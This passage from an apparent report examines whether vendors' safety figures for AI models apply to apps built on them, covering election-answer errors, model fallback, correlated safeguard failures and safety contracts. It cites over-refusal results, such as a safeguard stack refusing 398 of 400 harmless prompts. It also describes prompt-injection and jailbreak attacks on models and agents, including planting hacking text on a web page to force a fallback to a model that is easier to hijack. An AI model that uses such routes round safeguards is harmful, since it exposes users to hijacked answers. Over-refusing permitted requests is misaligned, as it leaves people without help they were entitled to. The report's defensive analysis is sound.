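In autumn 2026, a test of chatbots started a public argument about whether API results apply to the vendor's own product. The Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), put voters' questions to seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster NPR. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

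Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had separately compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar.

Neither reply settles the matter. IFPG's comparison was internal, so outsiders can't check how close "comparable" is. Anthropic's statement, as reported, doesn't identify a safeguard that would have corrected a wrong date. The Opus 5 card lends IFPG a little support because the claude.ai system prompt made no difference in the multi-turn election tests. However, those tests concern attempts to misuse the model, not the accuracy of its answers.

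Two companies already made this argument in 2024, when they told Proof News, for its article *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, that its testers had missed their election-safe responses by using APIs. The outlet pointed out that other companies use APIs to build these models into their apps and chatbots.

Whether Anthropic or IFPG is right, an integrator can't dismiss the one-in-three rate just because testers used the API, since its own app uses the API too. If Anthropic is right, an app built on the API may give worse voting information than claude.ai, and if IFPG is right, the two are about equally unreliable.

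Vendors also make improvements to their own apps that integrators do not automatically get. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a ChatGPT feature that provides registration rules, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local officials. Anthropic recently changed claude.ai's default instructions to improve its responses to people who ask for voting advice. An earlier NPR test showed why this might be needed. All five chatbots declined to recommend candidates at first, but four produced lists for some voters after two or three prompts.

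The voting test also shows that a good score on a related subject can mean little. Opus 5 declined all 300 election-related requests that broke Anthropic's rules. An integrator could truthfully quote that result for a voter-information app, but it measures refusal to help with deception, not whether the app gives correct registration deadlines. A figure for one language may not apply to another either. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) studied more than 150,000 answers for *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* and reported significant differences between answers to English and Spanish questions.

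### Reweighting the vendor's rates

If a vendor publishes a separate rate for each condition, an integrator can combine the rates in proportions that match its own app. The expected rate is each condition's rate multiplied by its share of use, added together:

app's rate = (share 1 × rate 1) + (share 2 × rate 2) + …

Suppose a vendor reports that attacks succeed 0% of the time in coding, 0.5% in browsing and 4% in documents. The vendor might well publish the average, 1.5%, as its overall rate. In an app where documents make up 80% of use and browsing the other 20%, the expected rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 0.5%, or 3.3%. That is more than double the overall rate, although every figure the vendor published was correct. An app used only for coding would have an expected rate of 0%.

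For an attack success rate, the shares should strictly be shares of attacks. Shares of ordinary use are a reasonable substitute when users come across attacks by chance, as when students find a poisoned page.

People may use an integrator's app very differently from the vendor's. About 0.51% of US conversations on claude.ai are specifically about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). If a third of those conversations contained a wrong answer, they would add only about 0.17 percentage points to the product's overall error rate, but an app that only answered voters' questions would have an error rate of about 33%.

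Reweighting fails when the app is used in a condition the vendor never tested. Suppose 70% of the study app's use is documents, 20% is browsing, and 10% is photographs of handwritten notes, and there is no rate for the photographs. Documents and browsing contribute 2.9 percentage points to the app's rate. The photographs could add 0 to 10 points, so the app's rate is between 2.9% and 12.9%, and only a test of photographs can narrow that range.

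Interactions between conditions cause a different error. The vendor's 4% for documents might be the average of 1% in short conversations and 7% in long ones. If students mostly read documents during long conversations, their figure for documents is about 7%, and the 80–20 app's overall figure is about 5.7% even if browsing is unaffected. Separate averages for documents and for long conversations would not reveal this, so the vendor would have to report the figure for the combination. With eight or more conditions, there are far too many combinations to test them all.

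An attacker who can choose the route will use documents, because they work best, and will succeed in 4% of attempts however rarely ordinary students upload files. For deliberate attacks, the highest rate on any open route is therefore a safer figure than the weighted average, which suits harm that users run into by accident. Closing a weak route, for instance by dropping file uploads, would also do more against such an attacker than improving a strong one.

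### When a different model answers

A vendor's figure may also stop applying over time, because the model behind an app can change while the name in the app's settings stays the same. Many vendors offer an alias, a general name that they can point at a new version whenever they like. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of safeguards for AI agents, Yang (2026) requested a model under the alias deepseek-chat, and deepseek-v4-flash answered all 1,638 calls. Using a dated version name, where the vendor offers one, avoids some of this problem.

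A newer version can be worse at a particular safety task. Yang had models judge whether an agent's proposed actions should be blocked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 let through 21 of 560 dangerous actions, and its successor, Sonnet 5, let through 95. Yang attributes most of the increase to the version change. An app maker that used Sonnet as a filter and upgraded without testing could have made its app less safe.

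In the same study, the vendor's service sometimes used a model that Yang had not requested. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5 through a coding-assistant program, in 112 batches of up to ten cases each. Opus 4.8 handled 50 of the batches. Twelve of those followed a refusal, and two showed the version change in the transcript. The other 36 showed the change only in a field that records which model answered each call.

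The rate of switching also varied between sets of cases. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one set, 50% in another and 32% in the third. A result labelled "Opus 5" would have described a mixture of two models, in proportions that depended on the material. Yang draws no conclusion about the cause. The pattern would fit a system that switches models for certain content, and Anthropic runs such a system.

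Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that classifiers check everything the model reads, including requests, files and search results. If they flag offensive hacking, Anthropic's own apps by default pass the request to Opus 4.8, tell the user, and stay on that model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. On the API, the integrator has to set up the switch.

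The same difference applies to Claude Fable 5, which was Anthropic's most capable generally available model when Opus 5 came out. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API treats a refusal by Fable 5's classifiers as a successful response. If the refusal comes before any output, the answer is empty, so an app that doesn't check for refusals could show a student a blank screen. Legitimate biology and security questions can trigger the classifiers. The integrator can list up to three fallback models to try in order, and the response includes the name of the model that answered. After a switch, later turns may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Server-side fallback isn't available through Amazon Bedrock or the Google and Microsoft clouds, where integrators have to use Anthropic's developer software or write the retry themselves.

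Switching models can greatly increase the risk of prompt injection. In the browser test with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8, more than eight times the rate for Opus 5. An app that falls back from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 can't quote the Opus 5 figure for the conversations that switch. Because the classifiers also scan web pages, an attacker could in principle plant text about hacking on a page to move a conversation to Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack.

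Testers therefore have to set fallback deliberately, as a test condition. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software lets them name fallback models. Two testers could both report on Fable 5 without noticing that one had counted refusals and the other had counted answers from Opus 4.8.

A vendor can change a model's safeguards without changing the model. Anthropic warns that Fable 5's hacking classifiers may change in response to feedback and experience, and it lists an update to the biology classifier dated 6 August 2026. A dated model name would not have protected an integrator from either kind of change. The study app's maker can at least record the date of each request and the name of the model that answered it. This takes almost no effort and lets the maker check later which published figures were relevant.

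### How components change one another

The parts of an app can affect one another even when the version is fixed and each condition is tested separately. Neumann and Singh call this the cascade. Each component changes what the next one receives, so an effect can grow, shrink or vanish along the supply chain. For example, a search tool adds information, a system prompt changes how the model treats it, and an output filter removes part of the result.

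The main example is an imagined mental-health chatbot for a company's staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combination as a mental-health crisis. The language model then writes a reply appropriate to a crisis, and the system files a formal report about what may have been one stressful afternoon. A test of the language model alone would find nothing wrong, because the model responded sensibly to its input.

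The study app could have a similar problem. Suppose its system prompt tells the model to follow the instructions in a student's worksheet, which is natural because worksheets consist of instructions. The vendor measured how well the model ignores instructions hidden in documents, so its rate would no longer be a sensible estimate for an app that tells the model to obey them, even though neither the model nor the prompt is faulty by itself.

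Neumann and Singh make a conceptual case and don't measure how often such effects occur, but Anthropic's results for Opus 5 include a real example. With fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, the combined system scored slightly worse on some measures of alignment than Opus 5 alone, because the older model behaves less well. Anthropic still believes the combination is safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing serious harm. Nobody could have predicted this trade-off from the safeguard's own test results.

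To measure the study app's robustness, the company needs to attack the whole app, since that captures every interaction at once. Neumann and Singh accept that such a test shows the outcome, but they point out that it doesn't explain what caused it. Before the company can repair a failure, or work out whether the vendor should, it needs to know which component was responsible.

Neumann and Singh want system-level audits to complement tests of the model, not replace them. Model-level tests allow a fair comparison between models when everything else is equal, and they show what a model can do if every other protection fails. If an attack succeeds in the vendor's test, the study app has the same weakness unless something in the app blocks it, but a clean result shows only that the model held up under the vendor's conditions. The Opus 5 card is therefore most useful to the study app's maker as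 a list of what to test first: long conversations, questions about eating, and harmful requests framed as fiction.

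## Why the protection of stacked safeguards cannot be multiplied

The study app's team multiplied a 2% attack success rate by the filter's 10% miss rate to get 0.2%. That is right only if the attacks that pass the filter are no harder for the model to resist than any others. But the 100 in every 1,000 that pass are the ones the filter failed to recognise, and they may also be unusually hard for the model to resist.

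### What overlap does to the numbers

Call the model's rate *p*₁ and the filter's rate *p*₂, and suppose that both layers face the same attacks. The share of attacks that beat both is

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Rho (ρ) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero if a miss by the filter doesn't change the chance that the model also misses, and positive if the two tend to miss the same attacks. The formula holds for any two layers because it only rearranges the definition of correlation. If each layer gets a 1 for every attack it misses and a 0 for every attack it catches, the covariance of the two scores is the joint miss rate minus *p*₁*p*₂, and each standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*,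 point out that the usual argument for stacking is the special case in which ρ is zero.

An attack that gets past both layers has to get past the stronger one, so the joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂. It also can't fall below zero, or below *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 if the layers are weak enough to make that positive. For the study app, the joint rate must be between 0% and 2%. The square root is 0.042, so the joint rate is 0.2% plus 4.2% times the correlation.

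| Correlation between misses | Attacks that beat both layers | Successes among the 100 attacks (of 1,000) that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (lowest possible) | 0% | 0 |
| 0 (independence) | 0.2% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.43 (highest possible) | 2% | 20 |

The team's estimate of 0.2% is near the bottom of the possible range. If the safeguards don't fail independently, the true rate can be at most 0.2 percentage points lower, but it can be 1.8 points higher. A correlation of only 0.05 between their failures would double the rate.

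The correlation cannot exceed 0.43 because the two miss rates differ. The filter misses five times as many attacks as the model does, so even with complete overlap the model resists most of what the filter lets through. Yang gives the general ceiling as √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))), where *p*₁ is the smaller rate. At the ceiling, the filter stops only attacks that the model would have resisted anyway, so a correlation of 0.4 between these two layers means almost total overlap, even though it sounds moderate.

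### Why separately built layers fail together

The vendor and the study app's maker have different staff, code and data, so their mistakes might seem unrelated. Software engineers once hoped for the same independence in critical systems such as flight control. Several teams would write the same program separately, and the system would act on the majority answer. If the programs failed independently, a few mediocre ones would make a very reliable system.

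Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that developing programs separately doesn't make their failures independent. They illustrate the reason with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one set of conditions and 60% under another. Someone picks the conditions at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the results were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. Both actually land tails in 26%, the average of 0.4² and 0.6², because the same conditions affect both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

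For programs, the conditions are the inputs. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a separately written program fails on input *x*. Two such programs both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the result is

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think unlikely in most applications. Otherwise, separately built programs fail together more often, on average, than multiplying their failure rates would predict. A low failure rate doesn't remove the problem, which depends on how much difficulty varies from one input to the next.

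The same thing can happen in the study app. Suppose one attack in ten is well disguised. The filter misses 55% of the disguised attacks and 5% of the rest, an average of 10%. The model fails on 11% of the disguised attacks and 1% of the rest, an average of 2%. Suppose the two layers fail independently within each group. The share of attacks that beat both is then 0.1 × 55% × 11% + 0.9 × 5% × 1%, or 0.65%. That is more than three times the team's figure, even though the only connection between the layers is that both fail more often on disguised attacks.

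The error from assuming independence grows as layers are added. Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. With five programs and a majority vote, failures fell about a hundredfold, while the independence formula predicted a fall of more than a hundred thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen programs rather than the five the formula predicted. Because no good data existed, Eckhardt and Lee chose how difficulty varied across inputs, so the example shows how large the error can be, not how large it usually is.

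*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard under one method may be easy under another. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) summarizes the result as replacing the variance with the covariance between the two methods' difficulties. Because a covariance can be negative, two layers can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the study app's filter caught every disguised attack and missed 11% of the others, its overall miss rate would still be about 10%, but only 0.1% of attacks would beat both layers.

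Popov and Littlewood also warn that some kinds of testing improve each program while making the programs more alike. The same can happen to safeguards. If a vendor trains its model against a well-known collection of attacks and an integrator tunes its filter on the same collection, both layers get better at stopping those attacks but remain weak against attacks outside the collection.

Theory can't supply the correlation for a particular pair of safeguards. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in their review *Modelling software design diversity* that independence is an untenable assumption and that someone has to assess the actual dependence, which is hard. Researchers tried to do this for AI safeguards in two studies from the second half of 2026.

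### Rules and model judges checking the same actions

An AI agent with access to tools can delete a database in one step, so operators often check each proposed action before it runs. Yang's October 2026 study mainly tested whether such checks fail together. It used 1,119 actions with known correct verdicts, including 560 that should be blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of the action. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus (an older version of Opus supplied some of that judge's verdicts).

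| Pair | Missed alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (Haiku and Opus) | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and one judge (Opus) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Adding a second judge halved the first judge's misses, while adding the rule layer cut them from 59 to 7, even though the rule layer was slightly less accurate by itself. Multiplying the miss rates underestimated the misses of the two judges combined by a factor of almost five, but was about right for the rules and the judge.

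To compare stacks, Yang calculates a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". It is the number of independent layers, all with the stack's typical miss rate, that would produce the joint miss rate actually observed:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The two judges have a *g* of 0.105 and a joint miss rate of 0.052, so they count as 1.32 layers. The rules and the judge together count as 2.06 layers.

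If two layers have different miss rates, the measure exceeds 1 even when the weaker layer adds nothing. For example, the study app's stack would score 1.26 if its filter caught only attacks that the model already resisted. Yang therefore reports the measure's lowest possible value next to each result.

Each pair of judges was worth about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the rule layer paired with one judge was worth about 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only 1.65. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, and its pairs with the other judges scored 1.26 to 1.34, much like pairs of Claude models. An integrator that uses one vendor's model to screen inputs for another's therefore shouldn't assume that the two models' mistakes are unrelated.

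Eckhardt and Lee's explanation accounts for part of this overlap. Yang used the mistakes of checks outside the pair to estimate how hard each action was to judge. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which checks were used for the estimate and what counted as a miss. The data don't show what caused the rest.

A layer's accuracy when tested alone did not reliably show how much it added to the stack. For each possible set of three judges, Yang listed the dangerous actions that all three had let through and counted how many a further layer caught. Across the four sets, the rule layer caught 86 and the remaining judge caught 22, although their solo miss rates were almost the same, at 13.9% and 13.3%. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's solo miss rate to 11.1% but added nothing to the stack, because the judges had already caught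 the actions these rules newly blocked. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself but caught 9 that three judges had let through.

Those counts treat a verdict of "send this to a human" as a miss. If such referrals count as catches, the rule layer's lead shrinks to 31 against 21. The choice matters most for GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Yang found five conclusions that reversed with the counting rule. A study app with nobody on duty in the evening should count referrals as misses.

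The encouraging result for rules needs several qualifications. The rules come from Yang's own software, whose developers had tuned them on one of the three sets of actions and patched them after seeing failures in another. On the remaining set, which covers areas such as cloud services that the default rules don't target, the rule layer missed 53% of dangerous actions. Even a layer that is independent of its partner can let through half of what the partner misses. On a further collection from a different team, where every layer missed most cases, the rule layer and the judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Yang's formal test also failed to establish independence, so the study supports only the conclusion that it detected no correlation between rules and judges.

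No attacker took part in the test, either. People or a model wrote the actions beforehand, and nobody adjusted them to get past a particular layer. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The near-independence is therefore evidence about accidents and untargeted attacks, but it is little evidence about an attacker who studies the stack.

### Seven safeguards under attack

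In a study from August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed did include attackers that adapt. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, two small open models from 2023. Two of the safeguards examine the surface of the text, two read the model's internal activity, one is a system prompt that encourages refusal, and one sends the model several altered copies of a request and takes the majority response. The seventh is a guard model, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. The attackers tried to get the models to comply with 100 harmful requests.

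Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people confuse three quantities when they say that safeguards fail together:

- *Shared vulnerability* concerns whether an attacker can obtain the same harmful answers past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each.
- *Shared misses* concern whether two safeguards let through the same prompt. The formula for the joint miss rate applies only to this quantity.
- *The assembled rate* is how often an attacker beats the complete stack when attacking it directly.

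None of these three can substitute for another. An attacker might get the same answer past each of two safeguards by using two different prompts, even though each safeguard would have stopped the prompt that got past the other. The study app's team hasn't measured any of the three, because the vendor attacked the model with one set of material and the company tested the filter with another.

The study's main finding, about shared vulnerability, is a null result. Alotaibi and Ahmed first ran the same attack several times against Vicuna with no safeguards. Any two runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. They used this as a baseline because no safeguard could have caused it. They then compared the safeguards in pairs. Excluding the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and none was measurably above the baseline. A second kind of attack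 gave the same result.

Despite this null result, the safeguards were not independent. Their failures had a correlation near 0.6, whereas independent safeguards would have one near zero. The null result means that the experiment gives no basis for attributing the overlap to similarities between particular safeguards. Most of the overlap, 71% by one method and 83% by another, reflected how easy it was to get the unprotected model to fulfill each request, much as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict. The result also doesn't show that strong safeguards have unrelated weaknesses, because the guard model failed too rarely to provide much data for a correlation.

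Safeguards' misses can be highly correlated simply because the safeguards block almost nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts. Two blocked none of them, so their misses had a correlation of 1. Two others blocked only 7 and 30, so four of the seven layers hardly ever changed the outcome. A safeguard that blocks many prompts can also add little protection. On Llama 2, one of the safeguards that read internal activity blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but prevented few harmful answers, because most of the attacks it stopped would have failed anyway.

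Multiplying the safeguards' separate attack success rates would have underestimated how often attacks succeeded against the assembled stack. On Vicuna, the six safeguards other than the guard model had separate rates of 65% to 75%, and the product of those rates is about 14%. A more careful prediction, which counts only the requests on which all six had failed when attacked separately, gives 47%. Attacks on the assembled stack succeeded 57% of the time. The best single safeguard had allowed 65%, so adding the other five lowered the rate by about seven percentage points. On Llama 2, attacks on the six-layer stack succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with a careful prediction of 1.3%. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did better than its stronger member alone.

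The guard model provided nearly all the protection, but its strength depended on the attack. It cut the success rate of the first kind of attack on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. The second kind, which used about a thirtieth of the search effort, succeeded 19% of the time against the guarded model and 22% of the time against the model with no safeguards. The 3% figure would have understated the guard's miss rate for the second attack by a factor of six. An integrator that tests its filter with one family of attacks has the same problem, and multiplying the result by a vendor's figure from another family makes the problem harder to notice.

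On both models, wherever there was enough data to tell, the assembled stack was weaker than its separately tested parts suggested. The study's percentages don't transfer to an app on a current model, because both models are weak by the standards of late 2026 and the study covers only single requests for harmful answers, with no prompt injection. But there is still reason to distrust a figure made by multiplying the layers' separate results, because an attacker can look for inputs that several layers are weak against.

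### The cost in false refusals

Every layer also blocks some harmless requests. Adding a layer can stop more attacks, but it can also block more harmless requests, because any one layer is enough to stop a request. If two layers independently block shares *f*₁ and *f*₂ of harmless requests, together they block 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂), which is close to *f*₁ + *f*₂ when both shares are small. Overlap helps here, because layers that block the same harmless requests block fewer in total.

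Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with 100 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8 by itself and between 8 and 39 with one safeguard added. Across the seven set-ups, 60 different prompts were refused at least once, so the complete stack might be expected to refuse 60. It refused 83, slightly more than the 81 expected if refusals were independent. Overlap between the layers' refusals should have kept the total down, but combining the layers cancelled that benefit.

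None of the safeguards, used alone, had refused the additional 23 prompts. Two of the safeguards change the text the model works from, and Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to how these changes affect the model and the other layers. The stack also refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless prompts from a benchmark for excessive refusals. It let through only about 2% of attacks, and a store page that reported this figure without the refusals would make the stack look excellent.

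The filter would wrongly block a smaller share of ordinary homework questions than of prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones. But attacks are rare in ordinary use, so false alarms can outnumber them even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one in 10,000 pages that students give to the study app contains an attack, and the filter wrongly blocks 3% of harmless pages. It will block about 300 harmless pages for every attack. Students whose lecture notes keep getting blocked may move to an app without a filter.

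A miss rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate from the same run, because a safeguard can also achieve a low miss rate by blocking too freely. In Yang's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed far fewer dangerous actions than Sonnet 5 did, but it also raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless ones, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. The model version doesn't fully explain this difference, since an earlier set of verdicts, also recorded as coming from Sonnet 4.6, had only 6 false alarms and somewhat more misses.

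### Counting the same filter twice

Multiplication fails completely when the vendor's figure already includes the filter that the integrator adds. Suppose attacks succeed against a bare model 20% of the time, and the vendor's scanner misses 10% of those attacks, which brings the rate down to 2%. The vendor publishes the 2%. The study app's team switches on the same scanner through the API, multiplies 2% by the scanner's 10% miss rate, and again gets 0.2%. The true rate is still 2%, because the team has counted one scanner twice. If the team never switches the scanner on, the rate is 20%.

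The desktop results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how easily an integrator could count the same safeguards twice. The 57.1% rate that VentureBeat reported for 200 attempts already included safeguards, which had cut the rate by a little more than a quarter. An integrator that took off another quarter for "the vendor's safeguards" would get about 43%, a rate that nobody has measured for any product. A careful reader can pick the right starting point when a vendor publishes rates both with and without its safeguards, as Anthropic did for Opus 5, but a single headline percentage doesn't show whether safeguards are already included.

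Partial double counting is harder to spot. The study app's filter might be a different program from the vendor's scanner but detect the same signs of an attack. If the vendor measured the 2% with its scanner on, the successful attacks are the ones the scanner missed, and a similar filter will probably miss many of them too. The filter's 10% miss rate comes from attacks in general, so it would be far too low for these.

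### What a second layer is still worth

A second layer still helps whenever it catches something the first lets through. A positive correlation reduces the gain without necessarily removing it. If the correlation in the study app is 0.2, adding the filter cuts successful attacks from 2% to about 1%. Halving the number of students who see a fake login link is a substantial benefit, though much less than the tenfold reduction the team expected. In Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical example, five programs together still failed about a hundred times less often than one. Littlewood and colleagues found clear evidence that diverse versions improve reliability, but also disagreement about how much.

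Even without knowing the correlation, the team can say that if the 2% really does apply to the app, adding a filter that only blocks pages won't push the rate above 2% for the same attacks, because the filter can't make a failed attack succeed. Layers that rewrite a request or query the model repeatedly could raise the rate. On one set of prompts in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 42% of the time without protection and 53% with the safeguard that uses altered copies, though the difference could be due to chance.

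A layer that works differently from the others is likely to add the most protection. Yang's rule layer caught many actions that several language models had missed, probably because pattern matching doesn't depend on how a model interprets the text. Yang recommends choosing layers by mechanism and then measuring the assembled stack.

The study app's maker might therefore get more protection from a simple restriction than from another model that checks pages for suspicious text. The app could refuse to display any link outside a list of approved sites. A link to an unlisted login page would then not reach the student, even if a poisoned page fooled the model. The rule would still fail if an attacker put a fake page on an approved site, and it would block some useful links, so the company would have to keep the list up to date.

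## Building a claim the integrator can support

The study app's team can still use the vendor's 2% figure if it reads it as a conditional guarantee that 2% of attacks on the model succeed when a product meets certain conditions. The vendor provides the evidence about the model, and the integrator has to show that its product meets the conditions before it can use the figure in an argument about that product. If a condition fails, the vendor's evidence doesn't apply to the app.

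Engineers who reuse components call this kind of guarantee a contract. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues define a contract as a pair of assumptions and guarantees. The component behaves as promised if its surroundings meet the assumptions. Their example is software that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader, a construction machine that scoops up and carries material. One contract guarantees that the arm stops within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of a stored position. It assumes, among other things, that the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians and that the stored position has not changed by accident.

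Šljivo and colleagues then fit the same software into two machines. The smaller one does precise work, often outside construction sites, and has a better sensor and a code that detects errors in the stored position, so the guarantee holds. The giant one doesn't meet the assumptions, so its maker can't rely on the guarantee, but doesn't need to, because the machine works on closed sites at tasks that call for little precision, where a slightly misplaced arm is no hazard. Nobody could tell from the software alone whether a machine meets the assumptions or needs the guarantee.

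Some contracts rest on test results. For these, Šljivo and colleagues advise stating the result as the guarantee and the test conditions as the assumptions. An integrator can rewrite a system card in the same way, even if the vendor never presented its test conditions as assumptions.

### How other industries reuse a supplier's evidence

Car makers buy many parts from suppliers that don't know which car a part will end up in. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012) includes a clause on these parts that is guidance, not a requirement. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German association of electrical and electronic manufacturers, the supplier assumes what a car will require of the part, builds the part to meet those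 requirements, verifies that it does, and writes a safety case for it. A safety manual lists the assumed requirements and the assumptions of use, which are conditions the buyer has to fulfil.

The car maker then checks that the assumed requirements match the real ones and that the car meets the assumptions of use. If the car maker can't achieve both, the part is unsuitable or the car maker has to add safety measures. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip, requires the system integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption of use.

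The method applies only partly to language models. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, but not how well a system performs when nothing is broken. A model that obeys an instruction on a web page may have no such fault, since it was trained to follow instructions. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), ISO's separate specification for AI in vehicles, covers unwanted behaviour caused by inadequate outputs.

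Unneeded functions are another difficulty. A reusable software part often has functions that a particular car doesn't use, and ZVEI lists ways to make sure nothing calls them, such as monitoring the program's flow or having the compiler remove dead code. The study app needs a model that can explain photosynthesis, but the same model can also write a convincing fake login page. Both abilities use the same text interface, so the company has no separate function to remove.

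Business software has a similar arrangement. A SOC 2 report is an independent auditor's report on the controls a service company uses to protect its customers' systems and data. Some of those controls work only if the customer does its part. A payroll service can require a password for every account, for example, but the customer has to close the accounts of staff who leave. Auditors call the customer's part complementary user entity controls. Safari Books Online's *AU-C 402 Audit Considerations Relating to an Entity Using a Service Organization* gives the US definition, which covers controls that the service company, when it designed the service, assumed its customers would have. If the service can't meet its objectives without them, the company's description of the service has to identify them. The definition comes from the rules for auditing companies that outsource work, and SOC 2 reports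 use the term in the same sense.

A type 2 report, the most thorough kind of SOC 2 report, includes the auditor's tests of the controls over a stated period and the results, according to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). A SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025 covered all of these except processing integrity for its API and several ChatGPT products, and OpenAI has since released one for 2026. None of the four subjects covered measures how well a model resists prompt injection. The study app's maker could truthfully tell a school that its vendor has a SOC 2 report, but the school would learn nothing from this about the risk of fake login links.

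The customer's conditions are also harder to check for a language model. Whether a company has closed a former employee's account is a yes-or-no question that anyone with access can answer. The matching condition for a language model would be something like "the system prompt doesn't weaken the model's resistance to hidden instructions", and nobody can tell whether that is true by reading the prompt.

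The remaining precedent is the safety case, which safety engineers have long used for trains, aircraft and industrial plants. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. Its four parts are objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope within which the case is valid. In a modular safety case, one part of the argument can rely on a claim that a separate module supports. An integrator could then include the claim "the model resists hidden instructions" and cite the vendor's module as support.

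In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this with a real vendor's safety case and an invented buyer. The buyer, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people, and its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Google DeepMind had published a case that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge of it. Over 12 weeks, a small team played RobotCorp's safety experts and decision makers and tried to use that case as a module.

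The attempt failed. DeepMind's case covered use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight of the model, which RobotCorp would not get when it bought the model. The case also ruled out only severe harm, which an earlier review had taken to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. And it had weaknesses that neither DeepMind nor the reviewers had resolved. The RobotCorp team had to design its own controls, and it scaled down the decision from deploying the agent to investing in more controls and evidence. Barrett had led the earlier review, so the team already knew DeepMind's case, but the mismatch in scope is clear from the case's top-level claim.

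Barrett and colleagues say that developers of the most capable models don't currently supply safety cases that customers can use as components. The integrator itself therefore has to assemble the vendor's side of the contract.

### A procedure, applied to the study app

1. **State the claim.** Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, treats a claim as ready for audit when a reader can identify its subject, scope, threat model (who might do what harm, and how), threshold, evidence and consequence for a decision.
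2. **List the vendor's assumptions.** These are the test conditions in the system card, rewritten as things that must be true of the product.
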